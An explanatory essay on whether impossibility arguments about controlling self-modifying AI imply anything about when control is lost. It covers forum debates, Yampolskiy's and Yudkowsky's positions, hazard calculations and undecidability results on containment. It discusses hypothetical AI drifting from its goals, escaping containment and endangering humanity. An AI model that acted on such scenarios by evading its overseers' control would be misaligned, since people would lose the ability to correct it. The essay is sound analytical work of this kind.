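# Does a proof that a self-modifying agent must eventually lose control say anything about when?

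## The objection, the arguments it answers and the terms

Whether anyone can keep lasting control of an AI system that changes itself is disputed in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Several writers argue that a system that keeps rewriting its code, retraining itself or building its successors must eventually escape control, however careful its makers were, and some of them describe the argument as a proof. A common reply is that, even if the proof is correct, the failure might come in thirty years or in a trillion, and that a result that holds only over unlimited time gives people alive now little reason to act on it.

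Both positions appear in the comments under "What if Alignment is Not Enough?", a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong by Will Petillo, a campaigner with the group PauseAI. Alignment means giving an AI system the goals its makers intend. Petillo was summarising substrate-needs convergence, an argument by Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen that even a well-aligned superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every field) would drift toward making the Earth unliveable for humans. One commenter found the argument plausible but doubted its timescale. The commenter supposed that the proofs were probably correct and "based on infinite time passing", since everything possible happens in infinite time. To the commenter, it seemed more relevant to ask whether the failure would happen before the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains. The commenter argued that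 for it to happen on a timescale that matters, the superintelligence would have to be incompetent, putting too little effort into watching for drift and correcting it.

Petillo agreed that such a system would be "incompetent" in the sense that it could not keep the consequences of its actions within the bounds of its initial values. He said more effort would not help, because he believed the task was impossible for any system. He wrote that the arguments behind his summary "do not posit infinite time passing, or timescales so long as to not matter", but he gave no figure for the timescale.

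The subject came up again in early 2025, when a commenter writing as Dakara took the critical side. *All of WillPetillo's Comments + Replies* records Dakara imagining a superintelligence with a hundred, or ten thousand, layers of defence, all of which evolution would have to defeat at once. In a later comment, Dakara allowed that evolution might manage even that given infinite time, but added that "we don't have infinite time". Dakara also argued that control need not last until heat death, because an aligned system might give humanity useful technology for twenty years and then destroy itself, in which case control would need to last only those twenty years.

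Landry conceded that nobody needs perfect prediction, or prediction of everything, and that what happens after infinitely long is beside the point. He said his claim concerned relevant time-frames, and that a superintelligence cannot predict whether its own existence over "the next few hundred years or so" will lead to the near-total extinction of humans. Further down, he put the harm itself within a handful of human generations. So the argument's proponents reject the reading that the critics attack. Whether their reasoning supports a claim about the next few hundred years depends on some distinctions that the thread never drew.

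### Self-modification, control and loss of control

A self-modifying agent is a system that changes its code, weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts), memory, tools or hardware, or builds its successors, and continues to act. For example, a program that runs a greenhouse might review its records every winter and rewrite its rules for heating and ventilation, so that by the tenth year it follows rules that no gardener wrote.

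Control is the ability to keep a system's effects within chosen limits. If the gardener wants the air between 10 and 30 degrees, control lasts as long as the gardener, or the program itself, can keep it there. Ellen, in *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, gives a more formal definition: system A controls system B when A can influence B to bring about the states A desires, out of all those possible.

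Loss of control occurs when a system's effects leave those limits and cannot be brought back. If the temperature reaches 33 degrees on a hot afternoon and the air cools after the vents open, that is an error but not a loss of control. But if a rewritten rule turns the heating off in January and the plants freeze, control over that outcome is lost because no later correction can revive them.

The choice of limits matters a good deal. Dakara pointed out that under a strict enough definition, nobody controls anything, not even a chair in an empty room, since a burglar might be moving it at this moment. Petillo conceded that a household robot could control the placement of a chair, and said the disagreement was about the setting in which a superintelligence would have to exercise control. That seems right but incomplete, because Dakara's example still rules out a definition of "control" that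 requires that nothing unforeseen ever happens. Under that definition, losing control is trivial and no cause for concern.

The parties also differ on who or what is doing the controlling, and within what limits. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety and security, mostly asks whether people can control the machine. Petillo asks whether the machine can control its own effects. Ellen's limits are the environmental conditions that humans need to survive, so a system could disobey its makers for decades without crossing those limits.

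### Four families of argument

Arguments from accumulated risk assume that each modification carries a small chance of fatal error. If the modifications never stop and that chance does not shrink fast enough, the cumulative risk (the chance that failure has happened by a given time) approaches certainty.

Arguments from undecidability draw on a result from the theory of computation that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever do a given thing. Landry applies this result to alignment and argues that neither people nor a superintelligence could check whether an arbitrary learning system is aligned.

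Theorems about repeated self-modification describe what happens to some property of an idealised agent, such as its goal, as the agent rewrites itself over and over. They are stated in terms of steps rather than years, and often concern what holds as the number of steps goes to infinity.

Arguments from evolutionary selection treat an advanced AI system as a population of parts, where those that happen to persist and spread displace the others, whatever the designers wanted. One of these arguments concerns *substrate-needs convergence*, which *The convergent dynamic we missed* defines as external selection of all components for "implicit needs", in contrast to the more familiar idea of a system that optimises internally for explicit goals.

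### Perpetual safety and perpetual learning

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024), Fridman asks Yampolskiy how probable it is that superintelligent AI will destroy human civilisation. Yampolskiy asks for the timeframe, and Fridman proposes the next hundred years. Yampolskiy gives no number in reply. He says that controlling a superintelligence is like building a "perpetual safety machine", which is impossible in the way that a perpetual motion machine is. He accepts that people may do a good job with the next few models, but says that the systems keep improving, learning and eventually modifying themselves, and that there is no second attempt when human extinction is at stake. He then recasts the question as whether people can write the most complex software ever made without a bug on the first try, and keep it free of bugs for a century or more.

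The question was about a hundred years, but the comparison with perpetual motion drops that limit. Physics rules out a machine that does work forever with no source of energy, but it allows a clock that runs for a hundred years, which is useful even though it will eventually stop. The point about bugs does keep the hundred years, but it sets a much stricter standard than control requires, since most bugs, like the hot afternoon in the greenhouse, are not a loss of control. Fridman presses this when he says there is a big leap from unintended behaviour to the death of billions. Yampolskiy answers that damage grows with capability. That may well be true, but it bears on how bad a failure would be and leaves open how soon one would come. Later in the conversation he says that defenders can "keep up for a while" though not indefinitely, but the dispute is about how long they can do so.

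*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses a group of language models to break arguments from the podcast into premises. In its reconstruction, Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. His stated premises include that perpetual motion is impossible, that there is no second chance, that formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) approaches certainty without reaching it, and that a self-modifying system can store parts of its code outside itself. An unstated premise is that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. None of the premises listed gives a rate of failure. The study also compares Yampolskiy with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks the risks are manageable. It finds that they agree about the present state of the technology but disagree about how fast capability will arrive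 and whether people can recover from failures. The disagreement about recovery concerns the "cannot be brought back" part of the definition of loss of control.

Ellen takes up the comparison with a perpetual motion machine but asks the reader to imagine a "perpetual learning machine" instead, which keeps modifying its internals in response to the world, well enough to go on running by itself. He supposes that only a tiny fraction of the paths open to it are safe for humans, so given enough time it should end up on an unsafe one. Unlike a perpetual motion machine, which fails by running down, this machine fails while still running, because it loses its capacity to run as intended.

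Ellen himself calls this an idealisation. He writes that no real machine outlasts the heat death of the universe, and he likens his device to the Carnot engine, the ideally efficient heat engine that nobody can build but engineers still find useful. The Carnot engine is useful because one can use it to calculate a number, the highest efficiency that any real engine working between two given temperatures could reach. The perpetual learning machine yields no such number for the lifetime of a real system. Ellen also remarks that the problem resembles perpetual control more closely the longer the term one has in mind, so the resemblance is weaker over short terms. He puts "long term" at hundreds of years in practice when he discusses the learning machine, and at over a thousand in *Fundamental Controllability Limits*. He gives both figures to explain what he means by the phrase and doesn't derive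 either.

### Five claims

The sentence "control will eventually be lost" can stand for at least five claims.

- (a) No guarantee: nobody can guarantee that control will last for ever.
- (b) Standing possibility: at every step, loss of control is possible.
- (c) The eventual claim: given unlimited time, loss of control is certain.
- (d) The bounded-time claim: loss of control occurs by year T with probability at least q.
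- (e) The comparative claim: loss of control comes sooner than the disaster that would have happened without the system.

The lack of a guarantee (a) concerns what people can know or promise, and it doesn't show that loss is possible at every step (b), or at any step. Suppose the greenhouse program uses its idle hours to test numbers against a conjecture in arithmetic, and will shut off the heating for good if it finds a counterexample. Suppose the conjecture is true but cannot be proved from the axioms mathematicians use. Then the program will leave the heating on forever, but nobody can guarantee that it will. Undecidability results allow such cases. They rule out a checker that works on every program, but a particular program may still be harmless.

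Loss can also remain possible every year (b) without being certain to happen eventually (c). Suppose the chance of losing the plants is one in four in the first year, one in eight in the second, and keeps halving each year. Loss always remains possible, but the yearly chances sum to one half, so the chance that the plants ever die cannot exceed one half (it is about 42 per cent). The maxim that everything possible happens in infinite time is a step from (b) to (c), and it fails whenever the risk falls quickly enough. Petillo's first critic overlooked this and so granted the proofs more than was necessary.

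If the hazard, meaning the chance of failure in the next year given no failure so far, stays at one in a trillion, loss is certain over unlimited time, as (c) requires. But the probability of loss over the next century is about one in ten billion, and it takes roughly 700 billion years to reach an even chance. The eventual claim guarantees that, for any probability below one, there is a date by which loss becomes that likely, but it doesn't give the date. (d) adds only that date. Since no physical machine gets unlimited time, (c) taken literally describes only idealised machines, and applying it to a real one requires restating it with a T.

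The bounded-time claim can also hold where the eventual claim is false. Suppose the greenhouse program has a 0.3 probability of killing the plants during its first decade, while its rules are still changing fast, and the gardener dismantles it when the decade is over. The probability that it ever kills the plants is then also 0.3, far from certainty. Dakara's superintelligence that helps for twenty years and then destroys itself is a similar case. Critics who show that a proof needs infinite time therefore show that it doesn't establish the risk of loss by a given date, but that risk may still be high for reasons the proof doesn't address.

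The comparative claim (e) needs two forecasts, one for the world with the system and one for the world without it. A ninety per cent chance of loss by 2200 would not settle (e) unless we also had an estimate of how long people would have lasted without the system.

### Who asserts which

Yampolskiy argues for the lack of a guarantee (a) but concludes something stronger. Fridman introduces him as holding that AI will "eventually" destroy human civilisation, with a probability of 99.99 per cent and many more nines. That is in effect the eventual claim (c), and the probability measures his confidence in it without indicating when the destruction would happen.

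The first commenter accepted (c) and wanted to hear about (d). Dakara did the same, then denied (d) for short horizons and treated (e) as the deciding question, measuring any failure against how long humanity would survive without the system. Dakara also proposed that a superintelligence could estimate its own hazard by running 10,000 simulations of 100,000 years each and checking whether its defences ever come close to a breach. Landry replied that theory and practice differ. The reply has force, because a simulation can only contain the dangers that its designer, human or not, thought to include. Still, Dakara's was the only suggestion in the exchange for measuring what was in dispute. *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* quotes a bolder critic, who maintained that a well-designed system could keep its copies almost free of corruption until heat death, which amounts to denying (d)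 for every date.

Petillo's post concludes that a superintelligence will "eventually" succumb to evolutionary pressure, which is (c), and his comment about timescales adds (d) without specifying T or q. He later condensed the argument into the formula y = x^a − x^b, which appears in his collected comments. Here y is the system's effect on the world (positive is good), x is its capability, a is the rate at which the power of its control system grows with capability, and b is the rate at which the amount to be controlled grows. If b is larger than a, then y is negative for every x above 1 and keeps falling as x rises. The formula does not include time, so getting a date from it would require knowing how fast capability rises and whether it stops. A system that stopped improving would stay at one value of y, and Dakara suggested that a superintelligence convinced by the argument could decline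 to become any more intelligent.

Ellen thinks (c) is true of his idealised machine and (d) is true of real ones, on a scale of centuries or more. Linda Linsefors, who has debated substrate-needs convergence with its proponents, was willing to believe that it would inevitably happen eventually. She wanted to know how long it would take, because people might be content with a long enough expected time, or with a low enough probability over a given period.

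Landry claims the most. He asserts (c), (d) with a horizon of a few generations, and (e) when he writes that humanity will for sure fare critically worse by building such systems than by not building them. His support for these three claims is uneven. The theorem he cites about undecidable properties of programs concerns what anyone can check, which is (a). His figure of a few hundred years first appears as the period over which a superintelligence cannot predict its own effects, but that inability doesn't show that a disaster will happen. When Dakara confined the question to twenty years, Landry answered that even then no one gets benefits without risk, which is (b), a claim Dakara had never denied.

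## When repeated small risks add up to certainty

The argument from accumulated risk is the simplest of the four because it requires no theory about machines. Its first premise is that every modification carries some risk, an application of Landry's remark that nobody gets benefits without risk. Its second premise is that the agent never stops modifying itself. A fatal mistake then seems certain to happen eventually.

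In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Imagine a world where minds run on physics*, one participant describes an AI that builds a slightly flawed successor, which does something a little stupid in turn, and so on until the world dies around the trillionth step. In this version small errors accumulate, whereas in the simple version each step is either harmless or fatal. Suppose a system fails once its goals have moved one unit from where they began, and each step moves them a millionth of a unit. If every step goes in the same direction, the system fails at the millionth step. If each step goes forwards or backwards at random, it takes a trillion steps on average to fail, because most of the errors cancel. If the errors shrink quickly enough, the goals never move that far. One formula covers both versions if the hazard can change from step to step.

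### The condition for certainty

Let p₁ be the chance that the first modification is fatal, p₂ the chance that the second is fatal given that the first was not, and so on, so that each p is a hazard. The chance of surviving n modifications is then

Sₙ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

and the cumulative risk is 1 − Sₙ. The formula doesn't require the modifications to be independent of one another, because each hazard already assumes that everything before it went well.

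As n grows, Sₙ either falls to zero, and failure is certain, or levels off at a positive number, which is the chance of surviving forever. If every hazard is below 1, that chance is positive exactly when the hazards are summable, meaning that their infinite sum is finite.

For any p, 1 − p is at most e^(−p), so Sₙ is at most e raised to minus the sum of the first n hazards. If that sum grows without limit, Sₙ goes to zero. If the total is finite, the hazards after some step add up to less than one half. The chance of failing during any stretch of steps is at most the sum of the hazards in that stretch, so a system that gets past that step has a better than even chance of never failing. Its chance of getting that far is above zero because it is a product of finitely many nonzero factors, so its overall chance of never failing is also above zero.

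The maxim that everything possible happens in infinite time holds for a die, where the chance of a six is the same on every throw, but fails when the hazards are summable. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) uses this condition to define bounded risk in a theorem about gates that screen modifications.

A better argument for certainty than the maxim starts from the fact that a machine of fixed size has only finitely many possible states. Suppose the rules by which it moves among them, including the effects of chance events such as stray radiation, never change, and suppose that some path leads from every state to failure. Then the chance of failure over any sufficiently long period is at least some fixed amount above zero, so the machine is certain to fail eventually. A system could avoid certain failure only by growing without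 limit, by making its surroundings steadily less dangerous, or by closing off every path to failure from some of its states. I think this makes eventual failure quite plausible for a machine of bounded size. But the minimum chance of failure may be extremely low. If the only path to failure requires a hundred memory cells to flip in the same second, and each flips independently with a chance of one in a thousand, the chance of failure is 10⁻³⁰⁰ per second.

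### The Borel–Cantelli lemmas

Probability textbooks usually approach sums of this kind through the two Borel–Cantelli lemmas. The first lemma is that if the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen. The second is that if the events are independent and their probabilities have an infinite sum, then with probability one infinitely many of them happen.

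Neither lemma quite fits loss of control, though the second looks like a formal version of the argument from repeated risk. Both lemmas concern whether events happen infinitely often, whereas loss of control needs to happen only once, so a system that meets the first lemma's condition might still make a fatal error. The second lemma requires independence, and the modifications a system makes to itself are rarely independent, since they share a design, a set of tests and a history.

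Suppose there is a one in ten chance that an electrician wired the greenhouse thermostat backwards, so that it keeps the heating off in cold weather. Before the first winter, the chance that the wiring will be wrong in any given winter is a tenth. Over endless winters those probabilities add up to infinity, yet there is a nine in ten chance that the wiring never kills the plants, because the wiring is the same every winter. The correct calculation uses the hazard, which is the chance that the wiring kills the plants in a given winter if they have survived until then. The hazard is a tenth in the first winter and zero afterwards, because if the plants survive one winter, the wiring must be sound, so the hazards sum to a tenth.

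### Three hazards compared

How fast the hazard falls determines whether failure is certain, but the date of failure depends on much more, as three examples show. In the table, the slow rate is 100 modifications per century and the fast rate is about 36.5 million.

| Hazard at step n | Chance of never failing | Median step of failure | Risk in a century, one modification a year | Risk in a century, 1,000 a day |
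| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in a million, always | 0 | about 693,000 | 0.01% | almost 100% |
| 0.01/n² | about 98% | none | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.01/n | 0 | near 10³⁰ | 5% | 16% |

With a constant hazard of one in a million per modification, the chance of survival falls to one half after about 693,000 modifications. At 1,000 modifications a day that takes 1.9 years, and at one a year it takes 693,000 years. The theorem and the hazard per modification are the same in both cases, and only the rate of modification differs. In practice the hazard probably depends on the rate. A system that modifies itself a thousand times a day is likely to make smaller changes than one that does so once a year, and each change may carry less risk. We therefore can't estimate the faster system's annual risk simply by multiplying the hazard of a large yearly revision by 365,000.

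If the nth modification carries a risk of 0.01/n², the first has a 1 per cent chance of causing loss of control, the second a quarter of that, and the third a ninth. The probability of never losing control is the infinite product of (1 − 0.01/n²), which equals sin(0.1π)/(0.1π), or about 0.984. Most of the risk comes at the start, and all the modifications after the hundredth together add only about one chance in ten thousand.

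A hazard of 0.01/n also shrinks towards zero, but its sum grows without limit, so failure is certain. The sum grows so slowly, though, that the median failure comes after roughly 7 × 10²⁹ steps. A system that modified itself a billion times a second would need about 22 trillion years to reach that point, more than a thousand times the age of the universe.

Whether a system is certain to fail eventually is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is over a century. At one modification a year, a system with the constant hazard is certain to fail eventually, but its risk over the century is 0.01 per cent. The risk over the same period is about 160 times as high for a system with the hazard 0.01/n², which will most likely never fail. The third example also weakens the case for dismissing a proof because it needs unlimited time. At 1,000 modifications a day, that system has about a one in six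 chance of failing within a hundred years, even though its median failure is trillions of trillions of steps away.

### When nobody knows the hazard

All these figures assume a known hazard, but nobody knows the hazard of a real system. Suppose an observer is sure that the hazard is constant but starts out regarding every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n successful modifications, the observer should put the chance that the next one fails at 1/(n + 2), by a rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace. After 10,000 successes that is about one in 10,000, and the odds of getting through another 10,000 are about even. The estimate falls because the observer has learned more about the system, even though the system is no safer. Eventual failure is still certain under these assumptions, because the observer gives no weight to a hazard that is zero or that falls.

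An observer who gives some weight to a summable hazard can't be certain that the system will eventually fail. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the true hazard is 0.01/n² and a 90 per cent chance that it is a constant one in a million. Then the system has about a 9.8 per cent chance of never failing, and no proof about the constant hazard would reduce that figure. Defenders of the claim that failure is certain therefore have to rule out summable hazards altogether, not just find them unlikely.

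After a million modifications without a failure, the observer in this example should raise the probability of the falling hazard from 10 to about 23 per cent, and after ten million to over 99.9 per cent. However, the same record does little to distinguish 0.01/n² from 0.01/n, because the chance of ten million clean steps is 98 per cent under the first and 85 per cent under the second. So a record that almost rules out the constant hazard still leaves open whether failure is eventually certain. This matters less for planning, because under either falling hazard the risk over the next ten million steps is below 1 per cent.

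Uncertainty about a hazard also makes its average misleading. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a system has a yearly hazard of one in a thousand or one in a billion. The average is about one in two thousand, and a system with that constant hazard would have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. But the engineer's system has a chance of about one half, because it will almost certainly last that long if it has the lower hazard and almost certainly fail if it has the higher one. Compounding the average hazard over a long period therefore overstates the cumulative risk, and the error grows with the length of the period.

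A record of safe modifications is reassuring only if the next modifications resemble the earlier ones. If the greenhouse program has safely adjusted its ventilation rules 10,000 times, that is decent evidence that the next adjustment will be safe, but poor evidence about what will happen when the program first rewrites the tests it uses to judge its own changes. A self-modifying agent that gains new abilities also gains new ways to fail, so its hazard could rise after years of success. The formula fits both rising and falling failure rates, so finding out which occurs as such systems change requires measurement.

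### What an impossibility proof would have to show

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a statement by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and gives its source as "Proving the Impossibility of Stable Goal Systems", a message to the SL4 mailing list dated 5 March 2006. According to Yudkowsky, a proof that lasting control is impossible would have to establish one of two things. The first is that an AI cannot copy or modify itself while keeping its decision system knowably stable, with "bounded low cumulative failure probability over many rounds of self-modification". The second is that nobody can knowably, and with low cumulative risk, tie the AI's decisions to the consequences its programmers intended, as the AI represents them in a changing model of the world.

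The greenhouse example shows why he needed both. The program might rewrite itself a thousand times without changing its instruction to keep the plants alive, which would satisfy the requirement of a stable decision system. But it might also replace its way of recognising a living plant with a statistical model that counts plastic plants too. The same instruction would then no longer apply only to the plants the gardener cares about.

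The simple argument from repeated risk doesn't meet Yudkowsky's standard. He asks whether cumulative risk can be low over "many rounds", which need not be infinitely many. Showing that every step carries some risk doesn't answer that, because the answer depends on the size of the risk and the number of rounds. A constant risk of one in a million per round gives a cumulative risk of 1 per cent after 10,000 rounds and 63 per cent after a million, so whether it counts as a failure depends on how many rounds one has in mind.

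In one respect, though, his standard is easier to meet than it looks, because he requires that the stability be knowable. A proof that nobody could ever verify a system's stability would therefore count as an impossibility proof in his sense, even if the system stayed stable forever. Such a proof would establish only claim (a), that no guarantee is available, and would not settle the eventual claim (c).

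Any such proof also has to cover every possible design. Yampolskiy quotes a later passage in which Yudkowsky points out that a single counterexample defeats a universal claim, and that this claim covers every possible mind and every possible process of optimisation. Under the condition on hazards, one design with summable hazards and a small total would be a counterexample. The critic in *The Control Problem* who expected a well-designed system to stay almost free of corruption until heat death was in effect claiming to know of such a design.

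In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post announcing a draft paper on his research with Herreshoff, Yudkowsky (2013) writes that the aim is for the total probability of catastrophe to have no significant component that arises independently at each modification. If each modification carried its own risk, keeping the total risk of a billion modifications to 1 per cent would require an average risk of about one in a hundred billion per modification. Even if tests resembled real use perfectly, engineers would need roughly 300 billion of them without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was that low. Yudkowsky therefore regards statistical testing as unsuitable for modifications that could fail catastrophically.

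He suggests that mathematical proof might do better. If the axioms are true, every theorem correctly derived from them is true, so relying on a thousand theorems is no riskier than relying on one. The chance that the axioms are false counts only once, like the chance that the electrician wired the thermostat backwards. A system that accepted only modifications it had proved safe could therefore have a total risk of, say, 1 per cent, however many modifications it made. The post limits the idea to certain kinds of modification during some stages of development, and describes the paper's contents as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". The outside world is much less predictable than the interior of a computer chip, so an agent acting in it must reason with probabilities, and the paper leaves the central problem open for such agents. The proposal shows that summable hazards are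 conceivable, but not yet that anyone can build a system that has them.

Yampolskiy sets a stricter standard. He concludes that people can hope at best for safer AI, never for AI that is 100 per cent safe, and that where the survival of humanity is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy 2022), the journal version of the paper, keeps both statements. The system with the hazard 0.01/n² fails this standard because it has a 1.6 per cent chance of ending in disaster. It may well be reasonable to find that chance far too high when everyone's life is at stake, but this is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and it would be the same if the total were fixed and known from the start. It does not support the claim that the total grows to 100 per cent.

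### From "certain" to "soon"

Yudkowsky also bet in 2017 that unaligned AI would destroy the world by 1 January 2030, according to a footnote in Yampolskiy's 2020 paper. Yampolskiy adds that Yudkowsky meant the bet to improve the chances of successful control, so it may be a poor guide to what he expected. Either way, he could not have derived the year from any argument about the sum of the hazards.

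People have also used accumulating risk to argue about when nuclear peace might fail. A remark often attributed to Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and campaigner for nuclear disarmament, compares that peace to a man on a tightrope. One may reasonably expect him to stay up for ten minutes, but not for two hundred years without an accident. Unlike Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine, the comparison has a time limit. Two hundred years contain about 10.5 million ten-minute periods. If the risk is constant, the walker needs it to be below about one in 15 million per period to have even odds of lasting that long, which no acrobat could achieve.

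The remark is persuasive because everyone has a rough idea of how often acrobats fall. Nobody had a comparable idea of how often deterrence fails, so Russell's image could not show whether to expect a failure soon or only after a long time. The image also leaves out that the walker might climb down or someone might put up a net, either of which would change the hazard.

In December 1960 C. P. Snow, an English novelist who had trained as a physicist, told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that if enough states made enough nuclear weapons, some would go off through accident, folly or madness. He predicted that without an agreement to restrict the weapons, China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and some of those bombs would go off within ten. He presented this as a certainty and said that disarmament involved only a risk.

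China tested its first bomb in 1964, within Snow's six years. But no nuclear weapon exploded outside a test in the ten years after his speech, and none has done so since. In his defence, the forecast was conditional, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. But the treaty let them continue testing underground and did not limit their stockpiles, and the combined American and Soviet stockpile roughly doubled over the decade. The danger he described, that more and more weapons would sooner or later lead to a mistake, had if anything grown.

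Snow's general reasoning may have been sound, but his rate was wrong. If "certainty" means a probability of 99 per cent, then an explosion within ten years implies a constant hazard of about 37 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of no explosion in the 65 years after his speech is about one in ten trillion. The record therefore rules out anything close to Snow's rate, but not a hazard of 1 per cent a year, which gives a 52 per cent chance of 65 years without an explosion, or 0.1 per cent a year, which gives a 94 per cent chance. Over Russell's two hundred years, those two hazards give cumulative risks of 87 and 18 per cent.

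## Proofs that safety cannot be decided in general

If engineers could check every modification before it ran and discard the harmful ones, nobody would need a guess like Snow's about how often things go wrong. People who argue from undecidability say that no such check can work in general, citing two theorems, from 1936 and 1953, on the limits of using one program to analyze another.

### Halting and Rice's theorem

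A program halts if it eventually finishes. We can often tell whether a program halts, but not always. For example, a short program can check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Most mathematicians believe Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, so nobody knows whether the program halts. Running the program would settle the question only if it halts, because a program that is still running might halt later.

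The halting problem is to find one procedure that correctly reports, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. If one did, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The program would loop forever if the prediction was "halts" and stop at once if it was "runs forever", so the prediction would be wrong either way. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) adds that any attempted procedure fails on infinitely many cases, though it may be right about many others.

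In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result about halting to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it ever prints the letter X or turns the heating off. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as its length, which anyone can check by reading it.

### From halting to harm

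*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to safety. Suppose a procedure called Harm could take any program and its input and always report correctly whether running the program would harm humans. For any program T, we could write a second program, HaltHarm, that first runs T with no connection to the outside world and then, if T finishes, harms people. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts, so applying Harm to HaltHarm would reveal whether T halts. Since T could be any program, Harm would solve the halting problem, so Harm cannot exist.

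If T searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, HaltHarm works like the greenhouse program that shuts off the heating if it finds one. Certifying HaltHarm as harmless would require proving the conjecture.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a procedure that allows a program to run if and only if it does no harm. Such a procedure would need Harm, so it cannot exist either. But this definition requires the procedure to be right about harmless programs as well as harmful ones. A procedure that blocks every program prevents harm, and so does one that allows only programs it has correctly proved harmless, although it will also block some harmless programs it fails to prove harmless. The theorem therefore does not rule out safe modification for an engineer willing to reject many good modifications to avoid one bad one.

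To apply the theorem to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could simulate any program. They support this with Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER), disputes this step. It points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. A system that could run any program need not do so, and its designers could prevent it from running arbitrary subroutines. Turing's remark helps CSER's case, since people with pencils are universal machines too, and their choices still follow some logic. CSER accepts that a complex program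 may have consequences that nobody foresees, and regards this as a serious source of risk.

### How Yampolskiy and Landry use such results

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an early version of the paper, called containment impossible in principle. The 2021 version limits the claim to "total containment" and adds that approximate methods might leave an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". The Max Planck Society announced the paper under the title *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which drops the qualification "total". Haider keeps the qualification in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, where she argues from the same theorem that complete control is unattainable and recommends working to reduce risk to a manageable level.

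Yampolskiy studies the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to that would also cover the easier cases. He agrees that people can fully verify and control a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe. Undecidability suits his purpose because a proof that no method works on every program is a proof about the worst case, but it doesn't show how common that case is. Programs that defeat a given checker might make up a tenth of the modifications an agent would propose, or practically none.

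Landry makes a stronger claim in the discussion under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, where he says that some relevant interactions cannot be predicted "no matter how much compute power you throw at it", and that this follows from logic rather than physics. He has conceded that neither perfect prediction nor infinite time is at issue, so his claim has to hold for rough forecasts over limited periods. The theorems about halting and harm do not obviously cover such forecasts.

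### Where infinity enters

The theorems cover programs of every length, with unlimited memory and time. A real computer has a fixed number of bits of memory, M, and so at most 2^M states. If it runs deterministically and receives no outside input, then after 2^M steps it has either halted or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat forever. Running it for 2^M steps therefore settles whether it ever halts.

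In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues reply that checking a computer takes a much larger computer, which would itself need to be checked by an even larger one. For an isolated machine, this overstates the memory required, since the checker only has to hold a copy of the machine's memory and a counter of about the same size. The real obstacle is time, because a machine with 300 bits of memory has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a phone has tens of billions of bits.

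Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that finite hardware does not remove the problem. He uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in every finite structure. Checking one fixed machine is possible in principle, though extremely slow in the worst case, but checking all finite machines is undecidable. He thinks a self-modifying agent requires checking all of them, because nobody knows which machine it will become.

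This argument is an obstacle to a guarantee for all time, but a guarantee for a century requires less. An agent with limited matter and energy can't grow without limit in a hundred years, so it has some maximum size, and there are only finitely many digital machines up to that size. Trakhtenbrot's theorem therefore doesn't make it undecidable whether they are all safe, but the number of cases to check is enormous.

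Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how long a simple machine can run before it halts. Busy beavers are Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape) that print as many symbols as possible for their number of states before halting. The five-state champion takes 47,176,870 steps, and one six-state machine takes more than 10^36534. Watching such a machine for a while is a poor way to learn whether it ever halts. But it is easy to tell that the six-state machine won't halt this century, because no computer could run it fast enough. The halting problem is hard partly because it includes halts that come too late to matter to anyone.

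### Prediction within a fixed time

Anyone can decide whether a program halts within t steps by running it for t steps. Whether harm occurs within t steps of a complete simulation can be decided the same way. It remains open whether a general method could find the answer faster than running the program.

Turing's argument also works with a time limit. Suppose a procedure could determine whether any given program halts within a trillion steps, and never needed more than half a trillion steps itself. A programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to itself and then, with almost half a trillion steps left, does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The procedure would be wrong about that program, so no such procedure exists.

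Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a general result of this kind, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. It says that computers given sufficiently more running time can solve problems they cannot solve in less. One such problem is bounded halting, which asks whether a given program halts within t steps. If t is a trillion, it has only 13 digits, but running the program for t steps takes a trillion steps, and each further digit multiplies the work by ten. No method avoids that growth for every program.

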